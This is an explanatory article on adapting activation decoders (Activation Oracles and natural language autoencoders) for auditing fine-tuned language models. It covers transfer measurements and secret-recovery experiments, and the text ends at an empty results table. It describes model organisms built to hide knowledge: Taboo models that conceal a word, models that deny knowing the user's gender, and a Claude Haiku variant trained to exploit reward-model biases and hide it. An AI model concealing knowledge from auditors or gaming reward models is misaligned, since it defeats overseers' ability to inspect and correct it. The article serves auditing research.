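# Adapting activation decoders to a fine-tuned target model with little extra data

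## What an activation decoder is, and what changes when its target is fine-tuned

An activation decoder is a language model trained to take the internal state, or activations, of another language model (its target) as input and describe in words what they encode. Researchers use decoders in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and in auditing, where an investigator tries to find out whether a model has knowledge or aims that don't show in its answers. A decoder normally learns from one particular model. But developers usually fine-tune their models, which means training them further on new data, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an auditor is more likely to receive a fine-tuned copy than the model the decoder learned from. The auditor can then keep the old decoder, train it further on the fine-tuned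 model's activations, or build a new one from the fine-tuned model's weights.

### What a decoder reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After every layer, it has a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. The length of this vector depends on the model's design. The target model that *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses has activations of 4,096 numbers.

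An activation depends on its own token and all the tokens before it, so it can encode much more than the meaning of one word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. At the end of the first line, its activation already encoded "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. When the researchers pushed that activation towards "mouse", the rhyme changed to match about half the time.

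The logit lens and sparse autoencoders are older tools for reading activations. The logit lens uses an activation to rank the words in the model's vocabulary, and a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features from a learned set. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) observes that such methods can express only what their fixed inventory contains. A decoder writes free text, so it can name a concept that nobody listed beforehand, but it can also write fluent text that is false.

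### A fine-tuned model with a known secret

Most of the fine-tuned models in this research were made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is scaled by a constant and added to W. Together, B and A are called an adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 64 (the shorter dimension of B and A) has about 524,000 parameters, compared with the 16.8 million that ordinary fine-tuning would change. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, which makes it easy to run both versions on the same text.

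To test an auditing method, researchers need a model whose secret they already know. They make one by fine-tuning and call it a model organism. A common one in this literature plays Taboo, a party game in which a player must get others to guess a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built the first 20 Taboo models in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). They fine-tuned each from Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B and gave each a different secret word. In the training conversations, which a stronger model wrote, the assistant gives hints over three to five turns and the user never guesses correctly, so the word never appears in the training text. The fine-tuned model has to infer the word from the hints and avoid stating or confirming it, even when a user guesses correctly.

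Asking the models directly for the secret word never produced it, and craftier prompts succeeded at least once in ten attempts for only 17.5% of the models. But when Cywiński and colleagues showed the hints to a separate language model, it guessed the word at least once in ten tries for 95% of the models. This is a concern when scoring decoders on Taboo, because a decoder might reconstruct the nearby hints from the activation and then guess the word from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, text inversion, as a major frustration in evaluating decoders, because a right answer obtained this way tells the auditor nothing beyond what the transcript already provides.

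Taboo models also differ in how strongly the secret is present in their activations. Training on a small, narrow dataset can leave an artificial trace there, which makes every activation-reading method look better than it is. To prevent this, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) mixed 300 Taboo conversations with about ten times as many samples of unrelated chat. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) trained some models on Taboo data alone and others on an even mixture of Taboo data and ordinary chat. Success rates from different papers therefore do not measure the same task.

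### How an Activation Oracle works

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) introduced the Activation Oracle (AO), a decoder meant to answer any question about an activation, including kinds of questions it was not trained on.

The auditor begins by running the target on a prompt and recording its activations at one layer. For a Taboo model the prompt can be a blunt demand for the word, and the best place to record turned out to be the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the model has written any hint. The auditor then writes a second prompt, for the oracle. It contains the number of the layer, a row of question marks that serve as placeholders (one for each recorded activation), and a question in ordinary English, for instance what the secret word is. As the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at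 the matching placeholder, just after the oracle's second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars denote a vector's length. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h, the activation already at that position. The oracle's remaining layers process h′, and the oracle writes its answer one token at a time. An earlier method overwrote h with v. Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the second layer but switched to addition because activations at the placeholders grew by a factor of 100,000 during training.

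An auditor who wants the oracle to describe only what fine-tuning changed can inject the activation difference, which is the target's activation minus the base model's on the same text and position. The formula scales this difference to full length however small it is, so the oracle receives the direction of the change but not its size. A trivial change and a drastic one are therefore injected at the same strength.

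A language model does not come with the ability to interpret foreign vectors in its second layer, and the oracle has to learn it from examples. Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about system prompts, the instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. The target might have orders to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe the assistant's tone from the activations.
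- 336,000 yes/no questions from seven existing datasets, on matters such as whether a review is positive, whether a statement is true, or what tense a verb is in.
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the tokens just before or just after the recorded stretch. Any text supplies its own answers here, so this kind of data is practically unlimited.

None of these examples deals with secrets that a model learned in fine-tuning. Every activation came from the base model, with the oracle's adapter switched off during recording. The paper's surprising result was that a decoder trained this way often works on fine-tuned copies too, which is why keeping the old decoder is a serious option.

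The recipe for training these decoders is still changing. Bauer and colleagues replaced the system-prompt questions with questions about how the target's own chain of reasoning continues, chosen to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. They also used text written by the target itself and injected activations from several neighbouring layers, at greater strength. On their own benchmark, where 0 means chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the largest single gain came from the new questions. The base model stayed the same throughout, so when one adapted oracle beats another, it is worth checking whether the better one simply had better training questions.

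### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a single activation, in the slot where the vector for an input token would normally stand, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees the description and nothing else, and computes a vector from it. If the description captured what the activation encodes, that vector should land close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimize the squared distance between the two:

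loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation from a large body of text, z is the verbalizer's description of h, and R(z) is the vector the reconstructor produces from z. All activations have length 1 in this calculation, so an NLA, like an AO, works with directions. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which equals 1 − (loss / loss from always guessing the average activation). FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average.

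The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a string of words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. For the open models, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those from which the reconstructor recovers the activation more accurately than from the rest of the group.

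If both halves start as untouched copies of the target, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never been trained to take a mid-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both halves a supervised warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write short summaries of what a language model would be attending to at the last token of a text snippet. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This step alone yields an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

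The method is usually called unsupervised, which is accurate for its main phase. However, the style of the summaries persists to the end of training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. The loss also does not directly reward true sentences. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentions, and the rate of such invented details stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved.

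### Three separate choices

Fine-tuning changes the target's weights, so the same text produces different activations, which a decoder trained on the base model has not seen in training. To adapt the decoder, an auditor must choose which weights it starts from, which model supplies the activations it is trained on, and what the answers in its training data are about. These choices are independent, although they tend to be grouped together as "retraining".

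The decoder's weights don't even have to come from the target, though it is convenient when they do. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a decoder whose vectors have 2,560 numbers to read activations that have 4,096. A small trained module converts the activations into vectors the decoder can use. The first stage of training updates only this module and leaves the decoder's language model unchanged.

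The table sets out four decoders that recur in the evidence on adaptation.

| Decoder | Starting weights | Model that supplies the training activations | What the training labels talk about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen AO, Karvonen and colleagues | Base model | Base model | System prompts, properties of the text, nearby tokens |
| Retrained AO, Bersia and Gaintseva | Base model | Target | The same |
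| NLA trained further on differences, Blasi Núñez and colleagues | Already trained base decoder | Other Taboo fine-tunes, minus the base model; also the base model alone | The vector itself, the other fine-tunes' secret words, answers to word analogies |
| Target-initialized NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Fine-tuned target | Target | Summaries of generic text, then the activation itself |

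The frozen decoder is the natural baseline. It was not trained on the fine-tuned target's activations or weights, and its training labels contain nothing about the target's secret.

Bersia and Gaintseva change one part of this setup by training a separate oracle on the activations of each target model. Their targets are 20 Taboo models made from Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. All the oracles had the same questions, answers and training procedure. The paper is not entirely clear about the starting weights. A general passage calls the oracle a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, which would make it target-initialized, but the more specific training appendix describes a LoRA adapter over Qwen3-8B, with the source of the activations as the only difference between oracles. If the appendix is right, a gap between two of these oracles must come from the activations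 they learned on or from ordinary training noise. That strengthens the finding that training on the target can create a blind spot for the word the target hides.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues took an NLA that others had trained on the base model and continued its training on activation differences from six Taboo models, with a bonus for descriptions that contained the right secret word. They scored it on seven other Taboo models, so they had retrained the decoder on models similar to its eventual target, but not on the target itself. The further training introduced both a new source of activations and new labels, so either could explain an improvement over the frozen NLA.

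Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized the target-initialized NLA from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The NLA's own training text contained nothing about this, but its starting weights came from a model that had been trained on fabricated documents describing those biases.

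In ordinary practice, the choices in the first two columns change together. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes AOs as typically LoRA adapters on top of the target model, and Anthropic also describes the oracle as usually starting as a copy of the target. This is practical because one set of weights in memory can serve as the target when the adapter is off and as the oracle when it is on. Now suppose an auditor repeats the standard recipe on a Taboo model whose word is "moon". The oracle trains on new activations, but it also starts from weights that were trained to give hints about the moon. If it then answers "moon", it may have become better at reading this target's activations, or it may have drawn the word from its own weights. Distinguishing these explanations requires another experiment, such as training a second oracle from base weights on the same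 activations.

Two papers that both report "training on the fine-tuned model" may therefore have tested different things, so they need to be compared column by column. The columns also pose different risks for an audit. A decoder trained on the target's activations can learn to ignore whatever is present in all of them, while the starting weights and the labels can give it the answer the audit is looking for.

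### What a new decoder costs

Training takes too much compute for an auditor to build every variant and compare them. The full AO recipe uses about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that training took 10 hours on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip for a target with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion. Bersia and Gaintseva needed about 18 hours per oracle on an older A100, which comes to about 380 hours for their 20 Taboo models and the base model.

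For a single audit of a small model, this takes one night on one chip, and Karvonen and colleagues are right to call it inexpensive. But an auditor checking 20 fine-tuned versions of a 70-billion-parameter model would need 1,800 H200 hours in total to train a fresh oracle for each one.

NLAs take even more compute to train. On Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning phase ran for a day and a half on two machines with eight H100s each, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. Blasi Núñez and colleagues give the compute needed to train a new NLA for every fine-tune as a reason to ask whether the old one can be reused. Because training is so demanding, they ran their own adaptation experiment on only the two smallest of their four models.

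Some of the decoder's training labels can be reused after the target is fine-tuned. Labels about the text, such as whether a review is positive, remain true whichever model processes it, so an auditor can keep the old questions and answers and run the fine-tuned target over the old texts to collect new activations. Labels about the model's behaviour are less safe to reuse. If a question is about the tone that a system prompt demands, and fine-tuning has trained the target to ignore such prompts, the stored answer no longer describes how the target behaves.

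Chip-hours also don't include the work of testing the retrained decoder. The published AO came with results on four auditing tasks, but a retrained one has none. Until someone tests it on known secrets, its answers about an unknown secret deserve less trust than those of the decoder it replaced.

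## Measuring whether the old decoder still fits the new target

An auditor who has the base model, its decoder and the fine-tuned target can test the old decoder before training anything. The activation shift measures the distance between the target's activations and the base model's on the same text. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well the old decoder's descriptions still capture the target's activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used both to test whether NLAs keep working on fine-tuned copies of the model they were trained on, and found that they mostly do when the fine-tuning is light. However, neither measurement shows whether the decoder's descriptions will reveal what the target hides.

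### An early precedent

Researchers were already reusing tools trained on a base model's activations to read its fine-tuned versions before decoders wrote text. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the tuned lens, which predicts the next token from a middle layer's activation. It works like the logit lens, except that a trained matrix and offset for each layer first convert the activation into the form the last layer uses. They trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and tested both on Vicuna. On text resembling LLaMA's training data, the LLaMA lens's predictions were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of Vicuna's own lens. On a set of assistant conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. They concluded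 that fine-tuning barely affects the representations a tuned lens uses, and that there is little need to train a new lens for each fine-tune.

Because this test included a lens trained on Vicuna, it showed how much retraining would have gained. The transfer experiment on NLAs had no retrained decoder to compare against, only the old decoder's performance on the old model. However, a tuned lens only has to predict the next token, which is much easier than describing an activation in prose. Sparse autoencoders have been reused in a similar way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one that OpenAI trained on the GPT-4o base model and then applied to chat activations from post-trained versions.

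### How far the activations moved

Measuring activation shift requires no decoder. The auditor runs the same text through both models and records the activation at the same token, at the layer the decoder reads. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first rescale every activation to the same length, √d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. The squared error between two rescaled activations a and b, averaged over the entries, then depends only on the angle between them:

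error(a, b) = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

To judge whether an error is large, they compare it with the base model's normal spread, σ². This is the average squared distance, again per entry, between the base model's activations on neutral prompts and the mean of those activations. The shift is the ratio of the two:

activation shift = error(target activation, base activation) / σ²

Suppose the target's activation has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the base model's, and the spread is 0.5. The error is 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1, and the shift is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning did not change the activation's direction.

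Blasi Núñez and colleagues interpret a shift above 1 as a bigger change than the usual difference between two neutral prompts. Under their formula, that threshold is nearer 2, because σ² measures distance from the mean, and two independent activations differ on average by twice that amount. The shift value also depends on the auditor's choice of neutral prompts. A narrow set gives a small σ² and makes every shift look larger, so shifts are comparable only when measured with the same set.

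### How well the old decoder reconstructs them

The auditor gets the FVE by running the old verbalizer and reconstructor on the target's activations. Its denominator is the same σ² as in the shift:

FVE = 1 − (average error between activation and reconstruction) / σ²

If the reconstructions have a cosine of 0.9 with the originals, the error is 0.2, and with a spread σ² of 0.5 the FVE is 0.6. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compute σ² once, from the base model, and use it for all of that model's fine-tunes. They then subtract the base model's FVE from the target's on the same prompts, so a negative change means the old decoder reconstructs the target's activations less well than the base model's.

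Activation Oracles have no reconstructor, so they have no FVE. The nearest substitute is to ask the oracle questions about the text that the auditor can already answer, such as which language it is in. If the oracle answers correctly from the base model's activations but not from the target's, it no longer fits the target.

### The transfer experiment

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic usually trained their NLAs on an early snapshot of a Claude model. The NLAs also appeared to transfer to the pretrained model and to other branches, though the researchers say they did not study this carefully.

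Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied it on the four open models with released NLAs: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, all in their chat versions. For each they took 20 Taboo models. They added five more models from the Qwen family:

- three LoRA fine-tunes on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports, which show emergent misalignment (training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave more broadly);
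- Human-Like-Qwen2.5-7B, which had one pass of LoRA training on a small dataset to make its tone more conversational;
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had over 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, mostly on code, followed by new instruction training.

The researchers ran each model on ten neutral prompts, which were plain sentences about trains, gardens or bakeries, and ten in-domain prompts that targeted its fine-tuning. The in-domain prompts were demands for the secret word for the Taboo models, and questions such as whether to double a dose of antibiotics for the medical model. The researchers recorded activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each prompt and at its end, giving 40 activations per model for each type of prompt.

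The table shows the results for the Taboo models, with median shifts and mean FVE changes over the 20 fine-tunes of each base model.

| Base model | Neutral prompts: shift | Neutral prompts: FVE change | In-domain prompts: shift | In-domain prompts: FVE change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
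| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

Fine-tuning moved the activations about three to five times as far on in-domain prompts as on neutral ones. An auditor who tests only neutral text will therefore underestimate the change on the prompts that matter.

Reconstruction held up well on three of the four base models. FVE rose significantly for every Qwen Taboo model on both types of prompt. On the Gemma models it rose slightly on neutral prompts and fell slightly on in-domain prompts, but the fall was not significant for any fine-tune. FVE fell significantly for all 20 Llama models, by 0.24 to 0.39 on in-domain prompts. But the Llama NLA started from a higher FVE, and even after these losses it reconstructed about as well as the Qwen NLA does on its original model. Llama is the only model of its size and family in the experiment, so the results can't show whether large models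 are generally harder to transfer to.

Reconstruction did not change significantly on the emergent-misalignment models or the conversational model. On Qwen2.5-Coder, it deteriorated so badly that Blasi Núñez and colleagues call the old NLA unusable there.

The Coder failure has two possible causes besides the amount of training. First, the NLA was trained to decode Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but Alibaba made the Coder model from the pretrained Qwen2.5 and gave it separate instruction training, so the two models may have changed in different ways from their shared base. Second, the Coder's extra training data was largely code, whereas the NLA was trained on web text and chat. The experiment included no target model with an amount of further training between a light LoRA fine-tune and 5.5 trillion tokens, so it does not show how much a target can be trained before the decoder stops working.

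### Why the shift does not predict the loss

Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the shift as a low-compute check before reusing an NLA, but their own data limit what it can predict. Gemma-3-27B had a much larger in-domain shift than Qwen and lost almost no FVE, while Qwen's FVE went up.

They also compared shift and FVE change activation by activation. For Llama, FVE fell by 0.28 per unit of shift, with a correlation of −0.74, so shift accounts for a little over half of the variation. For the two Gemma models, FVE fell by 0.10 and 0.08 per unit, with correlations of −0.32 and −0.26, so shift accounts for about a tenth of the variation or less. Qwen showed no relationship. A limit learned on one base model therefore can't be applied to another.

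Shift is more useful as a reference point for the change in FVE. If a decoder ignored the fine-tuning and described each target activation as it would have described the base model's, its reconstruction error would grow by the distance fine-tuning had moved the activation, so its FVE would fall by roughly the shift. Llama's in-domain FVE fell by 0.31 against a shift of 0.72, and Gemma-3-27B's by 0.05 against 0.52, so both old decoders evidently captured a good part of what fine-tuning had changed.

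This reasoning is less reassuring on neutral prompts. The shift there was only 0.09 to 0.18, so even a decoder that missed the change completely would lose little FVE. Missing a single secret word may also lower FVE only slightly. All 20 Taboo models learned the same game, and much of the shift may encode that game, so a decoder could describe a guessing game, leave out the word and still reconstruct the activation well.

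### How a good FVE can mislead

FVE can rise after fine-tuning even if the decoder's descriptions are no better. The formula divides the error by the base model's spread, and narrow fine-tuning may pull the target's activations closer together, which makes them easier to guess. For example, if the base model has a spread of 0.50 and an average error of 0.15, its FVE is 0.70. If the target's error is 0.12, its FVE is 0.76. But if the target's own spread is only 0.35, dividing by that gives an FVE of 0.66, which means the decoder captures a smaller share of the variation among target activations than it did among the base model's. This may be why Qwen's FVE rose, though Blasi Núñez and colleagues did not test it. An auditor can check by computing FVE with each model's spread.

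The in-domain prompts raise a similar problem. Ten prompts that demand a secret word resemble each other more than ten unrelated sentences do, but the formula uses the spread of the unrelated sentences as the baseline for both. Always guessing the average in-domain activation could therefore score well above 0, even though a score of 0 is supposed to mean no better than guessing.

More basically, false descriptions can still reconstruct activations well. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes a Qwen2.5-7B NLA that was warm-started on summaries Claude had deliberately made false. After the full training, a Claude judge found 99.3% of this NLA's claims implausible, yet its FVE was 0.68, against 0.70 for an NLA warm-started on ordinary summaries. Only 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims were plausible. The post suggests that a few correct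 details account for most of the reconstruction. Claude's false summaries still almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and an NLA warm-started only on the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. These were small training runs on a small model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims but has an FVE of only 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't mean truer descriptions.

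Nearby text can also account for much of the score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The NLA they compared it with, which reads activations at 12 positions, scored about 0.8. A verbalizer that only copied the latest words, a form of text inversion, could therefore pass a lenient FVE test on a fine-tuned target.

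Bazzani and Mossing also tracked several abilities of their NLAs during training. The descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even while reconstruction kept improving. But recovery of Taboo words improved for most of the run. So whether a higher FVE makes the descriptions more useful depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

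Results on the Taboo models also suggest that the change in FVE is an unreliable guide to how often an NLA names the secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the unchanged Llama NLA had by far the largest loss of FVE but still named the word at 14% of positions. The Qwen NLA's FVE rose, yet it named the word at only 20% of positions, compared with 26% and 27% for the two Gemma NLAs.

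### Reuse, investigate or rebuild

The checks are most informative if the auditor first runs the old decoder on the base model. The model card for kitft's Qwen NLA (*nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*) gives an FVE of 0.752 on a mixture of web text and chat. A much lower score for the base model on similar text suggests a mistake in the setup, such as reading the wrong layer, which the auditor should fix before blaming the fine-tuning.

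A real auditor doesn't know the target's domain, so a reasonable approach is to try prompts on many topics and look for those where the shift is unusually large. Those topics may also be a clue to what the fine-tuning was about. The auditor should also measure at the tokens the decoder will read in the audit. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured inside the user's prompt, so their FVE results do not cover the token that opens the assistant's turn, where Activation Oracles did best on Taboo. These measurements take little compute, since the released verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation, or roughly 10,000 tokens for 80 activations.

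No experiment has established a cut-off for either number, so the auditor has to judge from the pattern across topics. If FVE stays close to the base model's on every topic, with either denominator, the auditor should keep the old decoder and test whether it can name known secrets. The Gemma Taboo models and the emergent-misalignment models both meet this condition by the published measure.

If FVE falls moderately on neutral text and much more on certain topics, as it did for Llama, the decoder needs a closer look. It may still be usable, since Llama's was, but finding nothing in its descriptions of those topics is weak evidence that nothing is there. The auditor can read the descriptions where FVE fell most and check their claims against the text. The same check is worth doing if FVE rises but the rise disappears when the auditor divides by the target's own spread. If the descriptions have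 become vague or wrong on the topics under suspicion, the next thing to try is a short run of further training.

When reconstruction fails on ordinary sentences too, the auditor can't trust the old decoder on anything subtler and needs a new one. The auditor can sometimes anticipate this from the target's history. Trillions of tokens of further training, or descent from a different branch of the model family, are reasons to expect the Coder result and to plan from the start to build a new decoder.

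## Using the base-trained decoder unchanged

If the base-trained decoder still fits the fine-tuned target, the auditor can use it without further training. The auditor runs the target on a prompt, records its activations, injects them into the decoder and reads the answer. This often works in experiments on models with planted secrets, but the success rate depends on which layer and tokens the auditor reads, whether the base model is available for comparison, and how the target was fine-tuned.

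### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the question

An NLA reads one fixed layer, about two thirds of the way through the target, but an Activation Oracle can read several. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. On yes/no questions about ordinary text, the oracles did about equally well at all three depths. They also did well at one third and two thirds, which were not in their training data, but much worse at the earliest layers. Depth mattered more on models that keep secrets, where the middle layer beat the three-quarter layer on all three tests.

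The auditor must also decide which tokens' activations to inject. Using every token of the prompt worked better than using a single token on all the tests except Taboo, where the single token that opens the assistant's turn did noticeably better. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts named 4.4% of Taboo words from the whole prompt and 21.6% from that one token. Karvonen and colleagues could find the best token because they knew the secrets. They recommend the whole prompt as the default for real audits, where nobody knows the answers in advance.

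Less obviously, an auditor also has to choose how to word the question. For each secret-keeping test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. The Taboo question was "What is the secret word in this text?", which presupposes that there is a secret and that it is a word. An auditor with no particular suspicion would have to ask a more open question and would probably get vaguer answers from the oracle.

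### What frozen oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues tested their frozen oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model built by Cywiński and colleagues. The main results use activations from the whole prompt.

On the 20 Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time. The best earlier white-box method (one that uses the model's internals) was based on the logit lens and did so 4% of the time.

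Each User Gender model learned in fine-tuning that the user is male or female. The models tailor their advice to that gender but deny knowing it when asked. The oracle had to answer "Male" or "Female", so guessing would be right about half the time. It was right 97% of the time, or 99.5% when it read only the last ten tokens.

The Secret Side Constraint models receive an extra instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, and follow it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier white-box method. Before scoring, GPT-4.1 trimmed the oracle's conversational answers to the expected short phrase. This test is weaker evidence about fine-tuned knowledge than the other two, because the secret is in the prompt in encoded form, so the oracle only has to read what the target decoded rather than something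 stored in the target's weights.

Black-box methods, which use only a model's outputs, also did well on these tests. The best one started a user message with words such as "The secret is" and let the target complete it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tests.

Another test used ordinary facts instead of guarded secrets. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, assigned each a country and favourite things, such as a food and a sport, and fine-tuned models on 500 short texts about each person. They ran the target on a sentence that gave only a person's name and asked the oracle about the other details. The oracles for the open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

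These low scores are only partly due to the decoder. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, which is close to chance. The facts may therefore not be firmly present in the activations the oracle reads. For the Llama and Qwen models, the oracle did better than the target on the yes/no questions.

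An auditor can't tell a good answer from a bad one by its tone. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express doubt.

### Three secrets from the same text

A frozen decoder that names the right word might be reading the activation or guessing from nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a simple control to distinguish the two. It applies the four released NLAs, unchanged, to 12 Taboo models. Each of the four base models has three fine-tuned versions, one for each of the hidden words "moon", "ship" and "snow".

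Over whole transcripts, the NLAs output the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the base model. The control covers only the chat formatting and the user's message, which are identical for all three versions of a base model. At these positions, the NLAs output the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and a word belonging to one of the other two models at most 2.8% of the time. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 25% and zero. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

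One example comes from Gemma-3-12B, at a single token of a prompt asking for the secret word. For the "moon" model, the NLA described a word puzzle whose answer was likely to be the "name of the celestial body". For the "ship" model, it suggested the "opposite of a boat", and for the "snow" model, it described vocabulary about snow, ice and weather. The "ship" description also shows that an NLA can mix true and false details, since a ship is not the opposite of a boat.

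The secret was often readable before the target had written anything. On Llama-3.3-70B, the NLA named it at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% in the reply. On Gemma-3-27B, the NLA did slightly better on the reply, at 28% against 24% for the user's message. An auditor therefore doesn't have to get the target to give hints.

The auditor also doesn't have to describe every token. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to rank positions by their place in the chat format. They counted a transcript as a success if at least one description related to the secret. Describing only the top-ranked 5% of positions in each Taboo transcript kept about 96% of the success rate of describing them all, compared with 59% for a random 5%. But the ranking model learned from transcripts whose secrets were known, so an auditor would have to train it on other fine-tuned models and hope that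 the pattern carries over.

The experiment is limited in practice because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to notice it recurring across hundreds of descriptions, and some words recur for reasons unrelated to the target.

### Changing the input instead of the decoder

The auditor can leave the decoder unchanged and give it the difference between the target's and the base model's activations on the same text, instead of the target's activation alone. The target's activation encodes both the text and whatever fine-tuning added, and the text usually dominates. Subtracting the base model's activation cancels most of what the two models share, so the difference should mainly reflect the fine-tuning.

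This requires the right base model. An auditor inside a company will usually have it, but an outsider may not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that many frontier models have no natural reference model to compare with.

The subtraction also removes a large component that all of a model's activations share, which leaves a kind of vector that the decoder has not seen in training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore checked whether NLAs can describe vectors made by adding and subtracting activations. For a word analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman" and gave the result to the NLA. Across 30,176 such combinations, the description contained the fourth word (here "queen") 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted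 word.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the hardest part of the problem, which is reading a vector with no common component. The analogy adds two activations and subtracts one, so one copy of that component remains. Subtracting the base model's activation from the target's leaves none. Direct tests on fine-tuned models are needed to show whether a decoder can read the resulting vector.

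#### Auditing models trained on bad advice

Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test with frozen AOs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, giving six models. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. They ran each model and its base on a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the differences between their activations at the first ten tokens. They then asked the oracle an open question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"

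A GPT-5 agent received ten of the oracle's answers and had to work out what the target model had been fine-tuned on. Another model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the agent had found the topic, such as finance, and higher grades required it to notice that something was wrong with the advice. The oracle averaged about 2, the same as the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), an earlier method by Minder and colleagues. ADL reads activation differences without a trained decoder, partly by adding them back into the target model and seeing how its text changes. ADL needed about 100 trial runs per task to tune the strength of this intervention, while the oracle needed no tuning.

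Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 was close to the highest grade possible, because five of the six models behaved normally outside their topic. That may be too generous, since the models still gave bad advice within their topic, which a better method might have detected.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues later repeated the audit with NLAs included. They used three released fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B on the same three topics. No AO existed for this base model, so they trained one with the published recipe and left it unchanged. The agents using ADL, the AO or the NLA could not prompt the target. A black-box agent had no access to activations but could send up to five prompts to the target and its base. The table shows the average grades over five runs.

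| Target trained on | ADL | Frozen AO | Frozen NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
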